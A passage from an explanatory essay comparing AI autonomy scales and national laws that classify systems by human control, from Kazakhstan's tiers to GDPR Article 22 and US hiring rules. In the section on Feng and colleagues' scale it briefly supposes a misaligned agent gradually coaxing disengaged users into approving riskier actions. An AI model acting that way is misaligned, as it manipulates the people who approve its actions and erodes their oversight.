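| 0 | No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1 | Tool | The human controls the task and automates mundane parts of it | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a human calls on it | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or emerging AGI |
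| 3 | Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI or competent AGI |
| 4 | Expert | The AI leads; the human gives guidance or does subtasks | Advancing science with a protein-folding system | Expert AGI |
| 5 | Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that works alone | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

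Morris and colleagues say that capability "unlocks" the higher levels but does not determine which level people use, and that even level 0 remains useful for teaching and exams. They link each level to different risks, such as loss of skill at level 1, excessive trust at level 2 and mass unemployment at level 4. They keep two rankings to assess the combination, since the same model carries different risks as a consultant and as an agent.

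The last column forecast when each arrangement would work well, but people have started using some of them before then. The 2023 scale listed autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked", yet the agents in *Agents of Chaos* worked alone even though they could not reliably recognize their own limits. Morris and colleagues assume that a level 5 system knows when to consult a human. An agent that acts alone without knowing this is just as autonomous in the ordinary sense, and regulators would have more reason to worry about it.

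The refund agent raises the same difficulty. The AI leads on large refunds and an employee does one subtask, approval, which suggests level 4, but it handles small refunds alone, which suggests level 5. Yet a short script could pay small refunds by a fixed rule, and nobody would call it superintelligent. The shop's owner might even put the script at level 1, reasoning that the real task is running the shop and small refunds are a mundane part of it.

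### The user's role, from operator to observer

Feng and colleagues instead define their five levels by what is left for the user to do. Each level comes with controls that the agent must provide.

| Level | Role of the user | Division of work | Required controls | Example from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on demand | The user starts or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot |
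| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do parts of the work | Either can hand over control; both can see progress | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action is consequential | Approval requests, with conditions that the user can set | Devin, a programming agent |
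| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | An emergency off-switch | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

Users at level 3 can no longer edit the agent's work directly or take it over, as they can at level 2, but they can still pause the agent and ask for changes. At level 4, the agent's requests to the user become narrower. In Feng and colleagues' example, a level 3 agent may ask what format the user wants for a report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. Users who only confirm things tend to lose interest, and Feng and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent could exploit this by gradually getting them to approve riskier actions.

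This scale lists controls that a regulator could check for. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the body would run its own tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies to classify the agents they build, has adopted the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

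The test that Feng and colleagues sketch for assigning a level is less convincing. Evaluators first let the agent attempt a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If it does not, they add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds. An agent that has to stop for approval will rightly fail the first round, but so will one that never stops and does the job badly. The second agent could get a low autonomy rating because it is incompetent, even though the scale was supposed to leave out capability.

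The refund agent appears to be at level 4. The €100 limit is the kind of condition that level 4 lets a user set in advance, and it means the agent doesn't have to judge which payments are consequential. The same level covers both small and large refunds. It would also stay the same if the shop raised the limit to €10,000, even though employees might then go a month without approving a refund.

### Why one agent gets different levels

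| Scale | Refund under €100 | Refund of €100 or more | 24-hour reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 7 or 8 | 5 | No level |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | High on all four functions | Lower for deciding | Not scored |
| Morris and colleagues | 5, or 1 if the task is running the shop | 4 | Not scored |
| Feng and colleagues | 4 | 4 | Not scored |

Some of the disagreement is only about names. A "consultant" is an AI at level 2 in Morris and colleagues' scale but a human at level 3 in Feng and colleagues' scale. "Collaborator" is level 3 on the first scale and level 2 on the second. The term "level 3 agent" therefore means little in a contract or regulation that doesn't name the scale.

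The scales also measure different things. Lassiter and Bent distinguish scales based on how well an agent performs a task, on the agent's role and on the user's role. These differences reflect an old ambiguity in the word "autonomy", which Johnson and colleagues divide into self-sufficiency, or doing without help, and self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner is self-sufficient in a living room. NASA's engineers tightly controlled the Mars rover, so it had little self-directedness however well it drove. Self-directedness matters more for a law about human control, but Morris and colleagues' scale also reflects a good deal of self-sufficiency because it ties each level to the capability required.

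Scales also differ in what they rate. Sheridan and Verplank rated a single decision, so the two sizes of refund get different levels. Feng and colleagues rate an agent's whole way of working with its user, so both sizes get the same level. Johnson and colleagues observe that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Some cars in a driverless race run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, could follow a road but not cope with traffic, so they were fully autonomous at following an empty road but only semi-autonomous at the race.

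The rating also depends on whose control counts. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which for a refund is arguably the customer. The customer cannot edit or approve anything, and lacks even the observer's off-switch. The refund agent is at level 4 only if the shop is treated as the user. Their definition also allows the user to be another AI agent. If the shop gave the approval queue to a second agent, the refund agent would still be at level 4, with no human involved in any payment. This definition makes sense for engineers who want to connect agents, but a legislator who borrowed the scale would have to add that the approver must be a person.

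### One number for a whole system

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Defense Department, told the department to stop using such scales. A briefing on the Board's report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), worded the recommendation as "Abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". The Board thought that levels drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. Levels also gave the impression that a vehicle would stay at one level for a whole mission, when in practice control shifts between functions and from one phase to the next.

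The Board wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy, but insisted that humans supervise all autonomous systems "at some level", according to *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists. It proposed replacing the levels with a framework of three facets, which ClearanceJobs' *Unmanned systems missions uncoordinated hindered by design* (2012) lists as cognitive echelon, mission timelines and human-machine system trade spaces. In plain terms, designers should ask who in the chain of command controls what, how this changes during the mission, and what they give up by choosing one arrangement over another.

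Answering these questions reveals facts about the refund agent that are not included in any of the levels. The employee at the queue controls individual payments, but the manager who set the €100 limit has more influence over the total. Control also depends on when a payment is made. If nobody works at weekends, an employee can reverse a payment made on Tuesday morning but not one made on Friday night.

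Defenders of levels can answer that the Board's criticism applies more to how people used the scales than to the scales themselves. Sheridan and Verplank wrote about a single step. In response to the complaint that the levels gave designers no guidance, *Modeling Human–System Interaction* says that the original paper was never meant to give any, and Sheridan once remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The Board's own definition of autonomy, which Bornstein (2015) quotes in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, concerns "a particular action of a system" and does not rule out giving a level to each action.

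"Trade spaces" may help an engineer design a system, but a legislator needs a classification that lets a shop work out whether a rule applies to it. A law could keep a single number by classifying each system according to the action humans control least, among those with serious effects. That would be too strict for some systems, but it would stop a firm from hiding one dangerous automatic function behind an average.

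This repair works only if the law also defines what counts as one action. Otherwise an agent could avoid the wait on a €180 refund by sending two refunds of €90. The Board's objection is therefore convincing against a label for a whole system, but much weaker against a level assigned to a defined decision.

### High automation with high control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to putting human control and automation at opposite ends of a single scale, as Sheridan and Verplank's list does, because every gain in automation then looks like a loss of control. In 2020 he proposed two separate axes, one for automation and one for human control, and urged designers to aim for high levels of both. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer composes the picture, decides when to press the button and can delete the result. An airbag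 is highly automatic and allows almost no human control, which is appropriate because nobody could decide in time. A piano has little automation and leaves nearly everything to the player.

Morris and colleagues cite Shneiderman's view that automation is not a zero-sum game and consider it compatible with their own levels. But their levels still form a single line, which can miss changes in human control. Suppose the shop using the refund agent extends the reversal period from 24 hours to a week, caps the agent's payments at €5,000 a day and gives employees a button that suspends refunds to a suspicious customer. The agent still pays small sums at once without asking. The employees have considerably more control, but the agent's automation has not changed, and the agent gets the same level as before on every scale in the table. Under a law that relied on those levels, the shop would get no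 credit for the improvements and no warning if it later removed them.

For one decision at one moment, however, the trade-off is real, because the €60 is either paid before an employee agrees to it or it is not. The camera avoids the trade-off because the machine and the photographer control different things. The improved refund agent avoids it because people control the limits and corrections while the software controls the payments. Much of Shneiderman's case therefore depends on dividing functions as Parasuraman and colleagues did, with stopping and reversing added to the list.

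A second axis would also be harder for a regulator to assess than the first. An inspector can see from the software's settings that it pays small refunds automatically. But if nobody has pressed the reversal button for a year, the inspector may not be able to tell whether the agent makes no mistakes or nobody is checking its work.

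## National laws that sort AI systems by autonomy

Kazakhstan's AI law contains a much shorter scale than the engineers' lists, but unlike most of them, it covers whether anybody can undo a decision after a system has made it. The law, *On Artificial Intelligence* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2025), took effect on 18 January 2026. According to *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026), it was the first law devoted to AI in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc of five former Soviet states. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect four days later. Autonomy plays a part in both laws, and a smaller one in the EU's AI Act, but its practical effect differs a good deal between them.

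### Kazakhstan's three tiers

Article 17(2) sorts AI systems by their independence in making decisions and their impact on the user.

| Autonomy | What the system does | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Processes data and produces recommendations, forecasts or options | Always makes the final choice and takes the action |
| Medium | Processes data and makes decisions by itself | Correct or cancel those decisions |
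| High | Processes data and makes decisions by itself | Nothing, because correction or cancellation is excluded or technically impossible |

The online shop's small refunds are in the medium tier, because the agent pays them without approval but an employee can reverse them within 24 hours. If the shop removed the reversal function, the agent would move to the high tier even though its capabilities hadn't changed. On a strict reading, the large refunds are in the medium tier too. An employee approves each one, which suggests low autonomy, but the agent sends the money itself, and the low tier requires a person to carry out both the "final choice and actions".

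The parking office's automatic emails are harder to classify. Nobody can recall an email, but the office can send a second one that corrects the first. If that counts as a correction, the emails are in the medium tier; otherwise, a simple mailing script falls in the most autonomous tier. The law does not define "correct" or "cancel", and its medium tier covers both systems with a supervisor who can veto actions live and systems with a clerk who reads the log a week later.

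Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI* describes an early draft of the country's AI law, which reached the Mazhilis, the lower house of parliament, in February 2025. The bill had categories for assistants, which leave the final decision to the user, and for semi-autonomous systems, which decide within limits set by the user and can be overridden by a person. The top tier was fully autonomous systems, which decide regardless of any preset limits and outside their owner's control, and the bill prohibited anyone from creating or releasing them.

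The final text has no such ban. It leaves the rules for creating and operating highly autonomous systems to other laws. It also defines high autonomy differently, by whether a person can correct or cancel a decision, and no longer mentions preset limits. For example, a program might trade shares within limits set by its owner, who can pause it at any time but cannot cancel a completed trade. The draft would have classed this program as semi-autonomous, but it is arguably highly autonomous under the final wording. A ban based on the final definition could have covered a lot of ordinary software, so parliament was perhaps right to drop the ban.

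For now, the autonomy tiers have almost no legal consequences of their own, because no other article of the law attaches a duty to a particular tier. Owners of systems in every tier must manage risks, keep their systems secure and support users. The prohibitions in Article 17(3), which include manipulation, social scoring and detecting emotions without consent, also apply to every tier. Kazakhstan's most concrete rule about automated decisions is in its data protection law. Khamidullina and Greshnikov report that this law prohibits automated processing that changes a person's legal rights without explicit consent.

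Some of the general duties are hard to reconcile with the top tier. Article 8 obliges owners and users to ensure "continuous control" over a system, and Article 18 requires immediate measures, including a shutdown if necessary, when an owner discovers a risk of prohibited effects. An owner who can switch a system off may be able to meet these duties even if they cannot reverse its individual decisions. But a system that nobody could switch off would probably break the law, although no article bans high autonomy itself.

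### Risk levels alongside the autonomy tiers

Article 17(1) contains a second scale, for risk, which does lead to stricter obligations. Its levels depend on what would happen if a system broke down or stopped. At minimal risk, the effect on users would be minimal. At medium risk, users might work less effectively or suffer material damage or moral harm. At high risk, the result could be an emergency or serious harm to defence, the economy, infrastructure or human life.

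High-risk systems that count as critical information infrastructure must meet the same information security requirements as state systems. Khamidullina and Greshnikov add that the owners of these systems face mandatory audits and must keep extended technical documentation. For other systems, the amount of documentation depends on how much they affect people's security, rights and interests.

The two scales can give very different results for the same system. A program that forecasts electricity demand for the staff of a national grid has low autonomy because the staff make the final choice, but it could be high-risk if the grid depends on it. Software that refuses loans by itself could have high autonomy if the bank allows no appeal. Yet its risk level might be only medium, because if it broke down, the bank's employees could process applications by hand for a few days. Its worst effects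 are on applicants when it is running normally. The risk-level definitions do not cover these effects, and the autonomy tier that captures them carries no duties.

The law also assigns nobody to decide a system's autonomy tier, although it makes the owner or possessor responsible for classifying the system's risk under separate rules. Khamidullina and Greshnikov point out that the law does not define the roles of developer, distributor or integrator either. A shop that buys a refund agent from a foreign company sets its own €100 limit, but the foreign company decided whether the agent would have a cancel button, and both choices affect the tier.

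### Whose choice is the final one?

Online shops and news sites use software to rank products or stories for each visitor. A commentary on the site of Chambers, a legal directory, says a platform would make a fundamental error if it put its feed in the low tier on the grounds that the software only makes recommendations and the visitor decides whether to click or buy. The commentary interprets the person in the low tier as an operator on the platform's side, as in the usual idea of a human in the loop. The feed appears within milliseconds, so no employee can check it first and the system decides by itself.

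The statute gives the platform some support. The low tier covers software that produces recommendations, as a feed does, and "a person" must make the final choice. The statute does not require that person to be an employee, so a shopper could qualify.

But before the shopper chooses what to buy from a feed, the software chooses which twenty products, out of perhaps two million, the shopper will see. Nobody approves the software's choice, and the shopper cannot tell what it left out. The same difficulty arises at level 3 of Sheridan and Verplank's list, where the computer narrows the options before the person picks one. If the decision being classified is what to display, the feed cannot be in the low tier.

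Other parts of the law favour this view. Article 17(2) refers to a system's impact on "the user", and Article 7 gives rights to users about whom AI helps make decisions. In both places the user is somebody the system affects, which describes a shopper well. The draft, in Tengrinews' summary, left the final decision on assistants to the user, whereas the enacted law leaves it to "a person". That change slightly weakens the platform's case. (It may not have had much of one under the draft, whose user was somebody who granted the AI limited powers, which shoppers do not do.)

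The Chambers commentary is persuasive about the shopper, but its rule would not work for every recommendation. A driver who can follow a navigation app's route or take another road does not work for the app's maker, but clearly makes the final choice. A better test is whether the person makes the same choice that the software would otherwise have made. The driver chooses the route, as the app would have, but the shopper does not choose what the feed displays. On this test, the feed has medium autonomy as long as the platform can correct the software's choices, for example by removing a product or changing the ranking.

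Article 17(3) does not limit its strict prohibitions to highly autonomous systems, although the commentary suggests that they are aimed mainly at such systems and that a platform might therefore want the low tier. A feed that manipulates shoppers into harmful decisions is illegal in any tier, so a platform gains little today by choosing the lowest one. It could gain more if a later law attaches duties to medium or high autonomy.

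### South Korea's high-impact category

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires operators of "high-impact" AI to manage risks, explain results, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. Separate safety rules apply above a compute threshold. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, drew on a briefing by the Ministry of Science and ICT to describe high-impact AI as fully automated systems in critical sectors, where decisions made without human intervention could significantly affect people's rights or safety.

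The statutory definition has no such condition. The condition appears in *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, the guideline on operators' duties from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (과학기술정보통신부). The statute defines high-impact AI as any system that may significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights in one of ten areas, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, hiring and loan screening, transport, and the assessment of schoolchildren.

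Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI BASIC ACT GUIDELINE COMMENTARY SERIES (3)* (2025), a law firm's summary of the draft guideline on what counts as high-impact, describes a two-step test. A company first checks whether its system is used in a listed area, then assesses how significant the impact is, based on the nature of the rights at stake and how much the AI increases the risk to them. Human intervention can matter at the second step, since an employee who properly examines each loan application may catch the software's mistakes. It is one consideration among several, and the test does not require the system to be fully automated.

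The wording for hiring and credit also suggests that a system can qualify without making the decision itself. The same firm's *PUBLICATION OF DRAFT PUBLIC NOTICES AND GUIDELINES* (2025) describes this area as covering "decision-making and evaluations" that materially affect a person's rights and obligations. A score that a recruiter reads before choosing whom to interview is an evaluation. The ministry's guideline on duties also includes a worked example of the documents for a hiring system, so the ministry evidently expected some hiring systems to qualify.

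On the day the law took effect, press reports also disagreed about whether any system qualified yet. Jie wrote that, according to the government, no domestic service did, but that Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves under set conditions without a person ready to take over, could in future. Kim, in *South Korea enforces world's first comprehensive AI law*, reported the government as saying that only vehicles at Level 4 or above already met the threshold. Both accounts could be right if such vehicles meet the criteria but the ministry did not count any as a service in operation.

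The ministry released its final guideline on the high-impact category that same day and adopted a revised version on 29 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026), so the reports predate the current version. The statute itself does not mention driving levels. It covers the major operation of vehicles where the risk to life is significant, and a driverless car carrying passengers through traffic would be hard to exclude. This wording supports Kim's account of the category but does not show whether the ministry counted any vehicle already on the road.

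### How a final human decision changes the Korean result

The difference between the officials' description and the statute matters most for hiring and credit. If only fully automated systems count as high-impact AI, a bank could take software that rejects loan applications out of the category by having an employee confirm each rejection, even if the employee never disagreed.

This makes human control both a criterion for classification and a duty. A bank with a high-impact system must arrange human oversight. If it assigns someone to watch the system's rejections and step in when something looks wrong, the system still counts as automated and all the duties remain. If that person has to approve the rejections instead, the system is no longer high-impact, and the duties to explain its results and keep records for five years also disappear. Approval could therefore be cheaper for the bank,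 particularly if the person spends little time on it.

The oversight duty is flexible. Under the ministry's non-binding guideline, operators do not need to watch a system around the clock and may intervene constantly or only in exceptional cases, depending on the risk. They can give the job to existing staff if those staff have clear authority and criteria for intervening immediately. The law's enforcement decree also has an unusual requirement that operators publish the name and contact details of whoever oversees the system.

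Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, argues that a final human decision does not by itself settle how an AI system is classified. At a forum in Seoul, Kang said that if an employee consults an AI score for a job or loan applicant, someone has to establish how much the score influenced the result, and called for clearer criteria for doing so (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea* (2026), a checklist, similarly advises companies to record how people use a system's output in real decisions.

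This approach is closer to the statute and harder to evade, but harder to apply. The bank can easily prove that an employee clicked on every file, but it needs data on past decisions to prove that the employee would sometimes have disagreed with the score. A small employer may have made too few decisions to show this.

Kang also identified a gap unrelated to autonomy. The Act applies to businesses that provide AI, or products and services that use it. A bank that builds its own loan-screening software could argue that the Act does not cover it because it provides loans. Applicants might then never learn that AI had assessed them. Kang did not claim that this argument was correct, but asked for wording that would exclude it. In an interview for *‘영향받는 자’의 권리* (김, 2026), the digital rights advocate Jang Yeo-kyung said the Act's biggest problem was its exemption of hospitals and companies that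 use AI, because patients and job applicants are the people these systems affect.

In April 2025, civil society groups asked the government to widen the high-impact category, according to MLex's *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand* (2025). The arguments have had little chance to be tested in an enforcement case. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, guidance for American exporters, describes a grace period of at least a year during which the ministry will generally not investigate or fine anyone, except after serious harm such as a death. Fines cannot exceed 30 million won, or about $20,000.

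The law may change before the grace period ends. A working group began drafting amendments in September 2026, with AI agents among its subjects (이, 2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*). At the same forum as Kang, Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly's research service proposed separating the tasks that a person must check in advance from those an agent may complete alone, because a check after an agent has finished may come too late, while approval of every step removes much of the benefit of using one. This would require human control for particular actions instead of using it to classify whole systems.

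### The EU's test of influence

Jie contrasts the EU's focus on applications with Korea's technical thresholds. The contrast is fair for the most powerful models, but Korea's law also lists ten areas of use, much like Annex III of the EU AI Act, which includes hiring and credit scoring. The two laws differ more in what a person's involvement can change.

The Act's definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), distinguishes only coarsely between levels of autonomy. It covers machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy", which the preamble explains as some degree of independence from human involvement. The definition includes both a program that ranks job applicants for a recruiter and one that rejects them by itself.

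Article 6(3) then lets some systems out of the high-risk class although their use is on the list. A system qualifies if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning CVs into a standard format.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a letter.
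- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating or indexing documents.

A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, is always high-risk when its use is on the list. This exception to the exemption decides most hard cases. Scoring applicants on their likely performance or reliability is profiling, so an employer cannot avoid the high-risk classification by having a recruiter make the final decision.

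Even without profiling, human approval would not be enough for the exemption, which depends on the software's influence. Under the preamble, the system must have no impact on the substance of a decision, "whether human or automated". Software can have a large influence even when a person makes the final decision. For example, a recruiter with full authority to ignore a ranking may still start reading from the top.

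| Law | Software scores job applicants; a recruiter decides | Software rejects applicants by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan's AI law | Low autonomy, with no duties attached to the tier | Medium or high autonomy, with no duties attached to the tier |
| South Korea's Act, as officials described it | Outside the high-impact category | High-impact |
| South Korea's Act, on Kang's approach | Depends on how much the score influenced the recruiter | High-impact if the effect on applicants is significant |
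| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |

The oversight duty in Article 14 applies to high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. A system that acts alone therefore needs stronger oversight than one that advises, even though both are high-risk.

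The Act comes closest to requiring a human in the loop in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The proposal left the test of material influence in place.

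### China's extra review for highly autonomous systems

China requires a second ethics review for the development of some highly autonomous systems. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures on ethics review in 2023, which took effect that December. An annex lists research that outside experts must review after an institution's own ethics committee has assessed it. The list includes the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve risks to safety or personal health.

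Autonomy therefore triggers the second review only when the use is also dangerous. A program that books meeting rooms unaided does not need the review on this ground, and neither does a diagnostic tool that leaves every decision to a doctor. This avoids the main oddity of Kazakhstan's top tier, which could include a harmless script merely because nobody can undo what it does. However, the Chinese annex, unlike Kazakhstan's law, leaves the definition of high autonomy to reviewers.

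The review also takes place during development, before users have set any permissions. A company could design software that recommends drug doses to nurses and reasonably conclude that it was not highly autonomous. A hospital might later connect the same software to its infusion pumps and let it set the doses on its own.

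## The line between assisting and deciding in decisions about people

China's second review takes place before anyone uses a system. Some of the strictest rules in data protection law apply later, to a decision about a particular person, and only if no human made that decision. Article 22 of the GDPR applies, for example, when software by itself refuses a loan, rejects a job application or stops a benefit payment. It generally does not apply if an employee considers the software's advice and then decides, though the rest of the GDPR still applies.

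A rule like this needs a definition of a human decision, and courts, regulators and legislators have produced several.

### Article 22 step by step

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out the conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores. Article 22 applies if:

1. there is a decision about a person,
2. the decision is based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, and
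3. it has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Stopping a benefit has a legal effect. Refusing an online credit application or screening out a job applicant can have a similarly significant effect, and the GDPR's preamble gives both as examples. A film recommendation normally has neither kind of effect.

Article 22 describes a "right", but the CJEU treats it as a general prohibition, so a bank can break the law even if no customer complains. A solely automated decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their view and contest the result. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic of the decision. In *Dun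 & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which began when a phone company refused somebody a €10-a-month contract, the CJEU held that this information must be an intelligible explanation of how the system actually used the person's data.

A person who takes part before a decision is made can keep it outside Article 22. If the decision does fall under Article 22, human review afterwards is one of the required safeguards.

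Baum and Laux read the word "solely" literally, so that any human step in the chain could be enough to take a decision outside the article. European data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines they finalised in 2018. They wrote that an organisation cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in April 2023 in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court held that the company had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

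### When the score is the decision

The credit case is better known as SCHUFA, after a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information to its customers and made no decisions about loans.

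The CJEU disagreed and held that "decision" is a broad term that can include calculating the probability that somebody will repay a loan. The calculation was profiling by a machine, which met the second condition. It also affected OQ significantly, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that produces the score has already made an automated decision.

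This reasoning makes it unnecessary to examine what the bank's employee did. The court treated SCHUFA's earlier calculation of the score, which involved no human, as the decision.

The judges worried that companies could evade the rules if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ would then have had a right to an explanation, but the bank could not have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA knew, but would not have had to explain the score because it would not have made a decision.

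Whether a credit score counts as a decision depends heavily on the facts. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the score became a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behaved. The same score could be a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off and only information at a bank that treats it as one factor among ten, and SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses it. The court also didn't specify how often a lender must follow the score for it to count as a decision. "Almost all cases" is clearly enough, but a lender that follows the score 70% of the time is harder to classify.

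It is also less certain how the judgment applies inside a single organisation. An employer that ranks applicants with its own software has the information needed to explain the ranking, so a missing explanation is less of a concern. The broad reading of "decision" would still cover the ranking, however, and an employer would be unwise to assume that the judgment does not apply.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The new text would have listed the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also have let a company treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. It would not have settled what "solely" means. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to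 the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments then began negotiating over the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

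The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles. These have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

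The Act also made the rules for automated decisions much less burdensome. An organisation can now generally make significant decisions by software alone if it tells people about them, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Such decisions are still prohibited, with exceptions, if they use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* had criticised the bill for removing the earlier right in all other cases.

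The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, described a meaningful reviewer in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should be able to influence the result, have the authority and discretion to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. The review has to happen for every person, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The work of the engineers who designed the system doesn't count as human involvement either, because they finished it before the person applied.

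Most of this is older than the Act. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes earlier advice that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

The draft guidance also excludes some very simple automation. If a business decides which payment cards it accepts and its system rejects the others, the ICO treats the human who set the rule as the decision-maker. By contrast, a lettings platform whose software assesses prospective tenants on their payment history and behaviour makes its own decisions. This keeps trivial scripts out of the law, but it makes the test depend on the kind of processing as well as the human's role.

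The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets a much looser test of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence the decision. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have objected but never opened the file, even though the same conduct in a bank would not count as meaningful involvement.

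### Tests in three American jurisdictions

California's regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The regulations set three requirements for human involvement, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

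The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) first proposed a wider definition, which also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the agency dropped these words after public comments, to bring the rules closer to those elsewhere and make them simpler for businesses, and that it may return to the question. The agency also deleted its definition of artificial intelligence because the regulations no longer use the term, so the same definition covers an old credit formula and a new language model.

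Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, including those about jobs, loans and housing, must comply with California's rules from 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). They must notify people beforehand, explain on request how the technology reached its result, and offer an opt-out unless an exception applies. One exception covers businesses that let people appeal to a human.

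New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies only to hiring and promotion. It covers tools whose output employers use to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. That sounds broad, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed it to three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's score or ranking and considers nothing else.
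- The employer gives the score more weight than any other single criterion.
- The employer uses the score to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

Whether New York's law covers a hiring tool depends on how much weight its score carries, regardless of whether the recruiter is trained or has the authority to disagree. An employer that uses a covered tool must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice.

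The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* draws a wider line, covering technology that an organisation uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision, which can include one that a human makes. *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the Assembly's official summary, explains that people who receive an adverse decision can ask for meaningful human review. This right applies even when a human made the original decision.

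### One ranked list under each test

Suppose a thousand people apply for jobs. Software scores their written answers and gives the recruiter a ranked list of names, without the answers or the CVs. The recruiter may choose anyone. She invites the top twenty to an interview and rejects the other 980 with one click.

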